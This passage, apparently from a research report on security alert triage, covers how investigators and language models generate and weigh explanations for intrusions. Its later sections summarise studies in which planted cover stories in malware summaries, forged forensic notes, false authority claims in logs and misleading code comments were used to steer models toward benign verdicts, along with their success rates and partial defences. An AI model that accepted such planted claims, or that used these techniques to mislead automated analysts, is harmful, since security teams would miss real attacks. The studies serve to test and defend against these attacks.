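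Investigators may think of the right explanation but drop it only because it is unproven, and then nobody looks for evidence that might support it. Heuer gives the example of India's 1998 nuclear tests. Before the tests, US intelligence agencies had reported no indication that India would test in the near term. He advises analysts tempted to write "there is no evidence that" to ask whether evidence would be visible if the hypothesis were true. In the 02:10 case, "there is no evidence that anyone stole the vendor's password" means little, because a thief who types the correct password can produce the same sign-in record as the vendor.

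Heuer adds that, with ACH, one of the hypotheses would "certainly" have been that India was hiding preparations for a test. That is too confident, because the group that suggests the hypotheses can still miss one.

Limiting the length of the list removes more explanations. Pope and colleagues cite research which found that people have difficulty handling four variables while solving a problem and find five nearly impossible. They infer that reasoning deteriorates quickly beyond three hypotheses or three items of evidence. A language model does not share this limit, but a designer can impose one by asking for the three most likely explanations. The intruder in the table comes fourth and drops out if the model ranks explanations by how common they are, but comes first if it ranks them by prior times likelihood. A short list is much safer if the investigators cut it after considering the evidence.

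An intruder's behaviour can make these problems worse even without planted artifacts. Companies often schedule maintenance and backups at night, vendors sign in to support their products, and service accounts move large amounts of data. An intruder who uses the same accounts at the same hours produces activity that investigators can explain as routine. They may then stop listing explanations because the ones they have seem sufficient.

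### Fault trees with missing branches

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested how well people allow for what a list leaves out. They used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways something can fail into branches, to show why a car might not start. It had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems.

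In the version that Slovic and colleagues describe, 93 college students saw the full tree, and two groups of 29 and 26 saw trees with three of the named branches removed. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch on their tree. The researchers warned them that the named branches probably did not cover all possibilities. The researchers also ran the study with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

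If people had fully allowed for the removed branches, they would have moved the whole share of those branches to "other".

| Group | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" with full allowance | "Other" as estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

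Most of the missing share went to the branches that people could still see. Students who saw the full tree attributed 26.4 percent of failures to the battery. Deleting the starting, ignition and mischief branches and rescaling the remaining shares to total 100 percent would raise the battery's share to 43.2 percent, exactly the average estimate from the students who never saw those branches. Those students weren't asked to calculate anything, but they inflated the battery's share just as the arithmetic inflated the share for maintenance in the 02:10 case.

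Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as laypeople. This seems a little harsh, since the mechanics gave "other" about half of what it should have had, while students with the same pruned tree gave it less than a third. However, only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the pruned one, so the difference may not be reliable. A second study repeated the main result and also found that people who saw a pruned tree thought starting failures of any kind were less likely. If the same holds for alerts, a short list of possible attacks could make an attack of any kind seem less likely.

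In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) later tested three explanations for why people underestimate "other". People may fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. They found that failing to think of causes was a broad problem and that unclear categories added to it, but they could trace none of the effect to trust in the tree. The finding about unclear categories qualifies the original result, because someone who counts a loose wire under the battery branch when the ignition branch is missing has reclassified the cause, not forgotten it.

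Professionals show the same tendency. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues gave physicians short descriptions of patients and found that they tended to discount possibilities that nobody had spelled out. But naming more possibilities does not guarantee accurate estimates. *Auditor Probability Judgments* (2003) reports that when experienced auditors saw one hypothesis split into four that were together equivalent to it, its perceived likelihood more than doubled. An investigator who lists four kinds of intrusion beside a single entry for maintenance may therefore become too suspicious. These experiments did not involve security investigators or language models, so the size of the effect in alert triage is uncertain.

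### An entry for "none of these"

One apparent remedy is to add a residual hypothesis, an entry meaning that none of the listed explanations is true. This entry can have a prior probability. If the true explanation was missing from the initial list in 6 of a company's last 120 cases, the prior is 0.05. That is probably too low, since the company never learned the truth about the cases it closed wrongly.

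Its likelihood is much harder to set. Write R for the residual hypothesis, E for the evidence, and H1, H2 and so on for the explanations that nobody has listed. Then

P(E | R) = P(H1 | R) × P(E | H1) + P(H2 | R) × P(E | H2) + ...

The likelihood of a finding under the residual hypothesis is an average of its likelihoods under all the unlisted explanations, each weighted by its share of the residual hypothesis. An investigator would have to know the missing explanations to calculate it. Without further assumptions, the value could be anything from 0 to 1, and in the 02:10 case the final probability of the residual hypothesis could be anything from 0 to 84 percent. The table uses the three original explanations, the finding about the vendor's session, and a prior of 0.05 for the residual hypothesis.

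| How the investigators set the likelihood | Likelihood | Probability of the residual hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of the listed explanations | 0.0104 | 5% |
| Equal chance for each of 20 outcomes | 0.05 | 20% |
| A fixed value | 0.1 | 34% |
| Equal chance for each of 4 outcomes | 0.25 | 56% |
| Frequency in past cases with an unlisted cause | 0.3 | 60% |
| Perfect fit | 1 | 84% |

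If analysts assign the residual hypothesis the average likelihood of the listed explanations, its probability stays at its prior. This avoids inventing a number, but no evidence can raise that probability, however badly the listed explanations fit. Including the residual hypothesis therefore allows for an incomplete list but doesn't help analysts detect one.

If the residual hypothesis gives every possible outcome an equal chance, its probability depends on how the investigators divide the outcomes. If they ask whether a vendor's session started the transfer and whether the address was new, there are four outcomes, each with a likelihood of 0.25. If they replace the first question with which of ten accounts started the transfer, there are 20 outcomes, each with a likelihood of 0.05. The probability of the residual hypothesis then falls from 56 to 20 percent, although nothing about the intrusion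 has changed.

A fixed value for the residual hypothesis works like the threshold in an absolute-fit check, because the residual gains whenever the listed explanations fit worse than that value. The value is arbitrary, and it stops working as evidence accumulates. Suppose it is set at 0.1, maintenance is the true explanation, and each of ten independent items of evidence has a 0.7 chance under maintenance. Together the ten items have a chance of only 0.028, well below 0.1, so a longer investigation would favour "none of these" even though every item fits maintenance. Setting a separate value for each item avoids this problem but requires an arbitrary choice every time.

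Past cases provide a better basis for this estimate. A company would get the 0.3 in the table if it had found similar evidence in three of ten earlier cases with an unlisted cause. But ten cases is a very small sample, and it includes only cases in which someone eventually discovered the truth. It leaves out intruders who successfully passed for maintenance staff, and a new intruder may behave unlike any the company caught.

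If analysts assume that the residual hypothesis, "something else", fits the evidence perfectly, they get only an upper limit on how well the evidence supports it. Someone can always invent an explanation afterwards under which the evidence was certain. The ACH matrix makes this assumption almost by default, since hardly any evidence can contradict "something else". In nearly every investigation, a column for this hypothesis would have a C (consistent) in every row, so it would have an inconsistency score of zero and rank first. Analysts who add the column therefore have to leave it out of the ranking or score it another way.

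Investigators can also work backwards and ask what likelihood would change the verdict. With these priors, the residual hypothesis passes 50 percent once its likelihood exceeds about 0.2. A single unlisted explanation with a likelihood of 0.5 would be enough if it made up two-fifths of the residual hypothesis, and an intruder with stolen credentials might well make up that share. Asking whether such an explanation exists is more concrete than estimating the likelihood of the whole residual hypothesis, which nobody can do, but somebody still has to think of that intruder.

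## Generating more intrusion explanations

Investigators who add an entry for "none of these" still have to work out what the missing explanation is. In adversarial hypothesis generation, a second analyst or a language model does this. The second analyst assumes that an intruder caused the alert and writes several accounts of how it happened, each of which has to fit all the evidence.

### The procedure

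The second analyst receives the alert and the evidence, including items the first team set aside as undiagnostic, but not the first team's verdict, matrix or reasoning, which could draw them towards the same explanation. Any explanation they propose must also account for evidence that looks innocent. For the 02:10 transfer, it has to explain the correct password and the clean malware scan as well as the unknown storage address.

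An analyst can usually write a story that fits the evidence, so the fit proves little. Analysts must therefore derive from each story a prediction that nobody has checked yet and that would be less likely to hold if the activity were innocent. They merge stories that lead to the same predictions and test the rest. If a prediction holds, they add the story to the hypothesis set and score the new finding against the innocent explanations too. If a prediction fails, they treat the story as less likely, or reject it if the prediction was essential to it.

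Deception is also harder when investigators check predictions that the intruder did not anticipate. Fanti Rovetta (2020), in *Framing Deceptive Dynamics in Terms of Abductive Cognition*, treats deception as steering the hypotheses that someone else forms. Any hypothesis has endless implications, but people work out and check only a few. The deceiver has to guess which ones and make sure they hold. An intruder can easily prepare for a check that every investigator makes, but is less likely to have prepared for one that follows from an unusual explanation.

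For the 02:10 transfer, the second analyst might write four stories:

| Story | Vendor's sign-in at 01:52 | Unchecked prediction |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder stole the vendor's credentials | The intruder signed in | The vendor's session started the copying |
| An intruder controls a computer at the vendor | The intruder signed in | The vendor's session started the copying |
| An employee misused the service account | Coincidence | A staff computer connected to the server just before 02:10 |
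| An intruder altered the backup program | Coincidence | The program differs from a clean copy |

The analysts merge the top two stories because the company's own records cannot distinguish them, although the vendor's records might later. The sign-in, which the first team had set aside, is now evidence for the merged story, which requires it. Under the other two stories, it is a coincidence that happens on about one night in five, so the likelihood ratio is 5 in favour of the merged story.

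The investigators then check which session started the copying and find that it was the vendor's. This finding gave the intruder explanation a probability of 72 percent once that explanation was on the list. It does not rule out maintenance, because a genuine technician could also have used that session. But the merged story also predicts that nobody at the vendor will have a record of working on the server that night. The investigators can test this by calling the vendor on a number they already had.

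### Catalogues and goals

The procedure depends on the analyst thinking of the right explanation, and a catalogue of attack techniques can help. The best known is MITRE's ATT&CK, which groups attackers' methods by purpose. Working through it can remind an analyst of methods that were absent from the company's recent cases.

Some catalogue entries, however, are so broad that they fit almost anything. In one investigation described by Tsegai and colleagues, a model recommended escalating seven successful sign-ins to a mail account within three minutes, partly because they matched the ATT&CK entry "Valid Accounts". The challenger objected that this entry matches every successful sign-in and that a mail program reconnecting would produce the same records. The alert was indeed harmless. Evron (2026), in *Adversary Brains*, likewise warns that a set of common techniques does little to distinguish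 attackers, because so many use them. "Valid Accounts" would cover at least three of the four stories about the 02:10 transfer. An analyst has to turn it into a claim about a particular account before using it to make predictions.

Another approach is to work backward from what the intruder wanted. If the goal was the customer table, the intruder needed an account or program that could read it and a way to send the data out of the company. Listing everything that could read the table leads to the vendor, certain employees and the backup program, regardless of the alert's title. This method depends on guessing the goal correctly. An analyst who assumes that the intruder wanted customer data may miss one who copied the table to test whether anybody would notice. Analysts can combine the two methods by using a catalogue to find possible means and the goal to pick out those that would have been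 useful on this server.

### Models that make the same omissions

A company could also ask several models for explanations of the intrusion, or ask one model several times. This adds more if each attempt overlooks different things. Two instances of the same model learned from the same data, so if one misses an explanation, the other may miss it too. If they also read the same summary of the logs, both will lack whatever the summary left out.

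Hiding the first verdict removes only one of these shared influences. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested how much this matters, using 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code and documentation. Reviewers who began a fresh session had an F1 score of 28.6 percent, compared with 27.1 percent for those who reviewed the work in the conversation that had produced it. The difference was not statistically significant. Song's earlier paper, *Cross-Context Review* (2026), had given good reason to expect a larger difference, citing Tsui's finding that models often fail to correct errors in their own work that they correct in the work of others. Hiding the first verdict from the second analyst takes little effort and is sensible, but the evidence that it helps models is weak.

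Changing the model seems to help more. In Song's experiment, two fresh reviews by the model that had produced the work found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one of those reviews plus one by a different model found 56.7 percent. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, so some of the gain may come from a better reviewer rather than from mixing models.

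Correlated errors limit what extra models can contribute. If the errors of n estimates correlate at r, averaging them reduces error only as much as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.91 between two answers from the same small model to questions that require a rough numerical estimate, so thirty such answers are equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. For different models the correlation was about 0.59, so even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 1.7 independent ones.

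Better models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reported that the forecasting errors of models from three developers correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. None of these papers measured which explanations a model leaves out, but their results suggest that a human colleague may broaden the range of explanations more than a third model would.

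The alert-triage results support the same conclusion. Tsegai and colleagues tested five ways of organising an investigation, all using the same model. Together, these caught 199 of the 225 attack alerts (88 percent), while the best single approach caught 60 percent. But the five tended to miss the same attacks. All of them missed 26 of the alerts, compared with about nine expected if they had missed attacks independently at their individual rates. Escalating every alert that any of the five escalated would also have sent analysts 143 harmless alerts.

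Separate roles help with judging intrusion explanations, but there is less evidence that they help with finding them. Tsegai and colleagues' system, AIDA, has a separate challenger and judge. All 31 of the judge's corrections dismissed harmless alerts that the system had proposed to escalate, so none caught an attack that it was about to dismiss. The challenger raised no strong objection in any of the seven attacks that AIDA missed. In a smaller test with 300 alerts, removing the challenger made no significant difference, while removing the judge and letting the challenger decide increased false alarms from one to nine. Whoever writes the explanations should therefore not also decide whether to escalate.

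Separate roles do not help when they all lack the same evidence. In a second set of logs, AIDA missed one attack because the model searched for a web address that appeared only once in a long scan. The search returned only the original alert, and all three roles agreed to close the alert. A second analyst needs to run new searches as well as reread the results of old ones.

### A benchmark for generating hypotheses

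*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HypoArena, which tests how well models suggest explanations before anyone knows the answer. It has 988 cases from biomedical science, machine learning, social science, financial analysis, IT operations and safety investigation. None concerns an intrusion, but the closest are the 146 IT operations cases, which come from companies' published reports on system failures.

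Zhong and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to turn finished reports and papers into factual records without their conclusions, and checked the records for anything that still revealed the answer. A model then had to produce one hypothesis per record in the three scientific fields and any number per record in the other three, along with supporting evidence or a plan for testing them.

Many cases have several reasonable answers, so the researchers did not score against a single correct one. Instead, another model, Seed 2.0 Pro, compared the answers in pairs, judging each pair twice, once in each order. Its criteria included how well the facts supported each hypothesis and how many distinct possibilities the set covered. The researchers converted the results into ratings that started at 1500. Of the 15 models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at about 1654 and 1653, and Kimi K2.5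 scored lowest, at about 1290. Hypotheses drawn from the original documents scored 1591, below the top three models.

Each model also worked through the cases in a second mode, where it could choose from 12 structured techniques, including ACH, brainstorming, devil's advocacy and a premortem (assuming the leading hypothesis is wrong and working backward to find out why). Compared with answering in a single pass, this mode raised Kimi K2.5's score by 88 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by nearly 60. Nine models improved and six got worse, and the average change was close to zero. In IT operations, ten of the 15 improved and the average gain was about 13 points, which is small given that more than 360 points separated the best and worst models overall. Because the models chose their own mix of techniques, the results do not isolate the effect of ACH.

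One cause of the losses may be what the researchers call candidate compression. In several runs, a model generated many plausible explanations in its intermediate work but left most of them out of its final answer. An investigation could therefore lose the correct explanation even after a model had generated it. It is safer to save every distinct candidate until someone has tested it or decided it is not worth testing.

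The ratings are weak evidence of how often a model would list the true cause of an intrusion. The judge's instructions favoured a few well-supported hypotheses over many loosely supported ones, which is reasonable for a research proposal. But there may be little evidence of a quiet intrusion until somebody looks for it, so a list that includes it could be rated below one that omits it. A direct test would give the model solved intrusions without their outcomes and count how often its list included the true explanation.

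### Thousands of hypotheses at once

A computer can compare far more hypotheses than Heuer's limit of seven. Evron proposes storing thousands of them, each describing how a particular attacker or campaign behaves, and scoring every new observation against them all. He calls each stored hypothesis an adversary brain.

A brain consists of links between observations, such as one program starting another. Links that are rare in the company's ordinary traffic carry more weight. The system raises an alert when all of a brain's required links and enough of its optional ones match. Contradictory evidence counts against a brain, but missing evidence does not, because the company's sensors may not have recorded it. This avoids treating an empty search as proof of innocence, but it also makes a false hypothesis harder to reject.

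Observations that match no existing brain can start a new one. This could reveal an intrusion that no analyst had imagined, but the software looks for recurring patterns, and an intruder who copies one table on one night may not leave enough of a pattern. In tests on synthetic data, the software found a planted pattern in all 30 runs, but it also proposed about 25 harmless patterns per run.

Specific hypotheses produced far fewer false matches. A rule looking for two common events in any order matched all 6,000 synthetic records, each covering one machine for one day. In another set of 6,000, a rule requiring three common steps in order by the same user matched only five. For the 02:10 transfer, the hypothesis "a vendor signed in and data left the company" would probably match many harmless nights, while one in which the vendor's session takes over the service account and then copies the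 whole table would match far fewer.

Evron states that the paper reports no detection rate or false-alarm rate measured on records from working networks. The software also lacks the step that tries to disprove the leading hypotheses, which is the part of the design closest to ACH. Adversary Brains is therefore a proposal for storing and comparing many hypotheses, and it is still unknown whether it can find intrusions that analysts miss.

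### What extra stories cost

Each extra explanation is another chance to accept a false one. Suppose a false explanation has a 5 percent chance of passing its check by coincidence. With 20 false explanations and independent checks, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. Requiring each explanation to pass two independent checks lowers this to about 5 percent but takes more time.

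More stories can also make intrusion look more likely than it is. If an analyst gave each new story a prior of 5 percent, ten stories would put the probability of an intrusion at 50 percent before anyone considered the evidence. The analyst should instead set a single prior for intrusion before writing the stories, then divide it among them.

AIDA cost about 11 cents per alert with GPT-4.1, compared with less than 2 cents for a single pass. Analysts' time costs much more, and each false alarm leaves them less time for real attacks.

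### When to stop

Another story is worth pursuing only if checking it could change what the investigators do. Suppose they would otherwise close the alert. The expected value of the next check is then

p × d × (L − C) − (1 − p) × f × C − c

Here p is the probability that the story is true, and d is the chance that the check reveals a true story. L is the loss from closing the case on a real intrusion, C is the cost of a full investigation, and f is the chance that the check wrongly triggers one. The cost of the check, including the time needed to write the story, is c. The formula covers one story at a time and assumes that a full investigation would prevent the loss.

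Another example is a transfer on a night when no vendor signed in. Measured in hours of analysts' work, L is 1,000, C is 40 and c is 0.5. Each check has a 90 percent chance of revealing a true story and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm.

| Story | Probability | Value of the check, in hours |
|---|---|---|
| An employee misused the service account | 1.2% | 7.9 |
| An intruder altered the backup program | 0.5% | 1.8 |
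| An intruder used another supplier's account | 0.2% | −0.8 |
| An intruder reached the server through a test system | 0.1% | −1.6 |

The break-even probability is about 0.3 percent, so the investigators should check the first two explanations and stop. False alarms take up most of the time, averaging about two hours per check, while the check itself takes half an hour. Making the checks more reliable would therefore do more to justify a longer list than making them faster. If the possible loss were ten times larger, the break-even probability would fall to about 0.03 percent and all four checks would be worthwhile.

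Nobody knows the probability of an explanation that hasn't been written yet, but a company can estimate it by counting how often the fourth or fifth explanation turned out to be true in past cases. Like any count from closed cases, this estimate is probably too low, so when the possible loss is large, it makes sense to write a few more explanations than the estimate suggests.

Investigators can use the same reasoning to decide when they know enough to act. With these costs, a full investigation is worthwhile once the probability of an intrusion exceeds 40 / 1,000, or 4 percent. In the 02:10 case it is 72 percent. Suppose the vendor would confirm genuine work 95 percent of the time and mistakenly confirm an intruder's session 10 percent of the time. Even if the vendor confirmed the work, the probability of an intrusion would still be about 21 percent. Calling the vendor can help direct the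 investigation, but investigators should start without waiting for the result or for more explanations.

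## Planted evidence that supports an innocent explanation

Investigators who have listed the correct intrusion hypothesis may still reject it if the intruder has tampered with the evidence. An intruder who knows what traces a harmless fault leaves can try to leave the same ones. Those traces then appear in both intrusions and harmless faults, so they no longer distinguish the two. An investigator who does not allow for planted evidence will still treat them as strong evidence of a harmless fault.

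### How planting weakens a piece of evidence

Suppose that a few weeks after the 02:10 transfer, another table leaves the same server. This time the investigators judge from the evidence so far that an intrusion is four times as likely as a misconfigured backup. Then one of them notices that the backup program's settings changed that evening.

How much this should reassure them depends on three probabilities. Let b be the probability of finding such a change if the backup was misconfigured. b is high, say 0.8, because a fault like this usually follows a change. Let p be the probability of finding one if an intruder took the table and left the settings alone. If the settings change on about one evening in fifty, p is 0.02. Let q be the probability that an intruder would change the settings to mislead the investigators.

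In an intrusion, the change can appear in two ways. With probability q the intruder plants it. With probability 1 − q the intruder does not, and it appears by coincidence with probability p. Its total probability under an intrusion is q + (1 − q)p, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the misconfigured backup is

b / (q + (1 − q)p)

If intruders never plant such changes, q is 0 and the ratio is 0.8 / 0.02, or 40. The odds then shift from 4 to 1 for an intrusion to 10 to 1 against, which is a 9 percent chance of an intrusion. If half of all intruders would plant the change, the ratio is only about 1.6 and the chance of an intrusion is 72 percent, only slightly below the investigators' initial 80 percent.

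| Chance that an intruder plants the change (q) | Likelihood ratio for the backup | Probability of an intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 9% |
| 0.02 | 20 | 17% |
| 0.1 | 6.8 | 37% |
| 0.25 | 3.0 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 72% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 83% |

Even rare planting weakens the evidence. If intruders plant the change one time in fifty, as often as it happens by coincidence, the ratio falls by half. In the last row, where intruders always leave the change, it counts slightly against the backup explanation, because a genuine fault leaves it only 80 percent of the time.

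The denominator is never smaller than q, so the ratio can never exceed b/q, however unlikely a coincidence would be. If the settings changed on only one evening in 500, an investigator who ignored planting would raise the ratio from 40 to 400. But if one intruder in ten would plant the change, the correct ratio would rise only from 6.8 to 7.9. A small chance of planting therefore reduces the ratio most for the evidence that looks strongest.

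Several planted artifacts do not support the innocent explanation more than one does. Suppose the investigators also find an error message from the backup program, with the same values of b and p. If they treat the two items as independent, they multiply 40 by 40 to get a ratio of 1,600, which puts the probability of an intrusion at 0.25 percent. But if an intruder who plants one item always plants both, the ratio is b² / (q + (1 − q)p²). With q at 0.5, this is about 1.3, and the probability of an intrusion is 76 percent. That is higher than with the settings change alone, because a genuine fault is less likely to leave both traces than an intruder who plants evidence.

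In an ACH matrix, most analysts would mark the settings change as consistent with a misconfigured backup and inconsistent with an intrusion. Once they allow for planting, it is consistent with both and belongs on the separate list of items without diagnostic value, like Saddam Hussein's public statement in Heuer's example. The procedure can therefore handle planted evidence, but only if someone asks whether an intruder might have produced each item. Analysts can rarely put a precise number on q, but how hard the item would be for an intruder to fake gives some idea of it.

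### Malicious files with an innocent identity

Companies also use language models to judge suspicious files. A whole program is usually too large for a model to read, so other software extracts a summary: the system functions the file uses, any readable text inside it, and details such as its version number. Whoever wrote or modified the file supplied much of this information.

*ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when that summary contains a false account of the file. The researchers took 50 malicious Windows programs from MalwareBazaar, a public malware collection, and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to call each one benign, suspicious, malicious or unknown. It called 35 of them malicious. The researchers tested the attack only on those, so that files the model had already missed would not count as successes.

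The researchers then added a narrative that presented each file as part of a genuine security product. It described normally suspicious abilities, such as capturing the screen and reading the clipboard, as expected functions of that product. The change did not affect the code that the program runs, and the narrative contained no instruction about what verdict to give. The researchers fixed the narrative in advance and gave the model one attempt at each file. They also tried this approach on 40 malicious Linux files, with the narrative adapted to a Linux product.

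| Model | Windows files called benign (of 35) | Windows files not called malicious (of 35) | Linux files called benign (of 40) | Linux files not called malicious (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 31 | 16 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 | 25 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 3 |

For comparison, the researchers gave Gemini versions of the Windows files containing text that told it to override its instructions. None of the 35 verdicts changed to benign. Malware authors have tried this cruder approach too. Choi and colleagues cite Skynet, a sample reported by Check Point Research in 2025, whose embedded instructions also failed. A model can therefore reject instructions embedded in a file and still accept false claims embedded there.

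The weaker effects on the other two models are harder to interpret. Choi and colleagues measured them against Gemini's original verdicts, so a file that GPT-5.5 Pro had already called suspicious without the narrative would still count as a downgrade. The figures of 25 and 15 are therefore upper limits on what the narrative changed. The zeros don't prove immunity, because a model that accepted the story 8 percent of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of returning no benign verdicts on 35 files.

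Even a partial downgrade can help an intruder, because analysts often look at files marked malicious before those marked suspicious. When the models kept their verdict of malicious, their stated confidence still fell, by an average of 0.074 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 0.019 for Claude Opus 4.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models wrote these confidence scores when asked, so the scores may not reflect how likely the models were to change their verdicts.

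The narrative left the suspicious evidence visible but changed what it seemed to mean. Few ordinary programs capture the screen and read the clipboard, so these abilities point towards malware. Many security products also have them, so once a model accepts the claim that the program is a security product, the abilities no longer help to show whether it is malware.

A comparison of different stories on Gemini supports this account. Gemini called 29 of the 35 files benign when given a simpler version of the security-product story. It called 18 benign when given a claim of authorized security testing, and only 14 when told the file was a sample for academic research, a claim that gave no reason for the file's abilities. The Linux results also support the account, because many of those files resembled software that takes over routers and other connected devices, and a security product has less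 reason to behave like that. However, the Linux rate is a share of all 40 files, while the Windows rate covers only files Gemini had recognized, so the gap between 40 and 86 percent is only approximate.

The claimed identity is a planted artifact, so the same formula applies. Suppose that among files with these abilities, malware outnumbers genuine security products by 20 to 1. Nine in ten genuine products carry a matching product description, and one in 1,000 malicious files would match it by coincidence. An analyst who ignores planting gets a ratio of 900 in favor of a genuine product and a 2 percent chance of malware. If one malware author in ten plants such a description, the ratio for the same file falls to about 9 and the chance of malware rises to 69 percent.

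A planted story can also count against the file. When Claude Opus 4.7 kept its verdict of malicious, its written reasoning often treated the story itself as suspicious, because genuine products rarely contain text that justifies their behaviour to analysts. In the formula, b is high for an ordinary product name but probably small for an unprompted justification. If 1 percent of genuine products and 10 percent of malicious files contained such a justification, b/q would be 0.1, so the text would favour malware by at least ten to one.

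### Warning the model about false claims

Choi and colleagues then added a verification prompt to the model's instructions. They warned the model that an attacker could control text, names and descriptive details in the file, and told it to verify any claims the file contained about itself. They did not mention cover stories, so the prompt was not tailored to their own attack. The researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same 35 modified files with and without the prompt.

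| Verdict on the modified files | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 29 | 15 |
| Suspicious or unknown | 2 | 7 |
| Malicious | 4 | 13 |

The prompt helped. Fourteen files lost their benign verdict and none gained one, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the model still judged 42.9 percent of the 35 files benign. It called only 13 malicious, although it had called all 35 malicious before the researchers modified them.

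One likely reason is that the prompt asked for checks the model could not fully perform. The summary did not include verified facts about the file's origin, such as whether it carried a valid digital signature from the company it named. The model could compare the story with the functions listed in the summary, but the story already explained those. Choi and colleagues propose, but did not test, having the extracting software verify such claims itself and label each one as verified, unverified or contradicted.

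The experiment also included no genuine security products, so it cannot show whether the prompt makes the model wrongly suspicious of them. If Gemini called 90 percent of genuine products benign with or without the prompt, a benign verdict on a file that carries this kind of narrative would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 without the prompt (0.90 / 0.83) and 2.1 with it (0.90 / 0.43). The improvement would be smaller if the prompt made the model reject some genuine products. A company that automatically closes cases on a benign verdict would gain very little protection from a ratio of 2.

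### Why instruction detectors miss false evidence

Most defences for models that read untrusted data look for instructions. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* why such defences miss false claims. They study digital forensics, where investigators examine seized computers and phones. The person under investigation may have written most of the evidence, and the investigator must read it.

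If an attacker plants a false note that a file "has been verified irrelevant," a human will take it as a claim to check, while a model may follow it as an injected instruction to leave the file out.

Defences against injected instructions can miss false evidence that contains no instructions. The detector DataSentinel gives a model a test instruction along with the untrusted data and checks whether the model still carries it out. If it doesn't, the data probably contains a competing instruction. A false date or a forged log entry gives the model no reason to abandon the test instruction, so the data passes. Other defences mark untrusted text to help the model distinguish it from its real instructions. Breitinger and colleagues cite a result in which marking cut the success of injected instructions from over 50 percent to below 2 percent, but marking does not stop a model from using a forged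 log entry as evidence.

The researchers' first demonstration tested a false claim together with an instruction to the reader. They built a disk image with two photographs of rhinoceroses and a note that posed as the output of an image classifier. The note claimed that the animals were triceratops and told the reader to disregard the earlier label. Gemma 4 12B, a small model running on a local computer, then searched the disk to answer whether any pictures were classified as rhinos. It answered no and cited the note.

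The note contained both a claim and an instruction, so the result, which came from a single run, cannot show which one changed the answer. Separating their effects would require repeated runs with the claim alone, the instruction alone, both together and neither. Breitinger and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept and report that larger models fell for the attack less often in wider testing. In some of those tests, the attack failed only because the model never opened the note.

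The original search tool returned only text, so the model could not look at the photographs. In a more informative follow-up, the researchers gave Gemma 4 12B access to the photographs, and it flagged that the note contradicted them. The note had been persuasive partly because the model had no access to the evidence against it. An investigator would have seen the mistake at once by opening the photographs, but might not have opened them after receiving a clear answer.

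Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, ran a larger test, closer to alert triage. They generated artificial security logs, added deceptive text to 120 malicious entries, and asked GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, to classify each one. Direct orders to ignore its instructions never made the model call a malicious entry benign. False statements attributed to a security administrator did so for 68 percent of the entries. A prompt that labelled each field and warned that its content was untrusted cut this to 15 percent. However, these statements too mixed a claim with an instruction, because they told the model what verdict to give. The test shows that an order backed by false authority can work where a bare order fails, but it does not measure how well a false record would work without any order.

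### Planted comments that changed few verdicts

Breitinger and colleagues acknowledge that false claims do not always work, and cite an experiment on code review. Programmers explain their code to other people in comments, which the computer ignores. A malicious programmer could therefore claim in a comment that dangerous code has already passed a security check.

Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, wrote 100 short code samples in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one known security flaw. Eight models reviewed them without comments and again with comments that, for example, cited a fictional audit or claimed that another system already blocked the attack. The table shows how many flaws the models found, and how many changed from found to missed or the reverse.

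| Model | Found without comments | Found with planted comments | Newly missed | Newly found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 |
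| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 |

If the comments had misled the models, new misses should clearly outnumber new finds. Across all eight models there were 48 new misses and 53 new finds, which shows no sign of a general effect. No single model showed a statistically significant change, and the smallest p-value was 0.219. However, with samples of this size, a significant result for one model would have required at least six new misses and no new finds, so a small effect on one model could have gone undetected.

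More elaborate comments did no better. On 30 of the samples, Thornton tried three kinds, including fabricated sign-offs and misleading references to real security standards, and found no measurable loss in detection. The models seemed to find more flaws with these comments, mostly because the 30 samples happened to be easier than the other 70.

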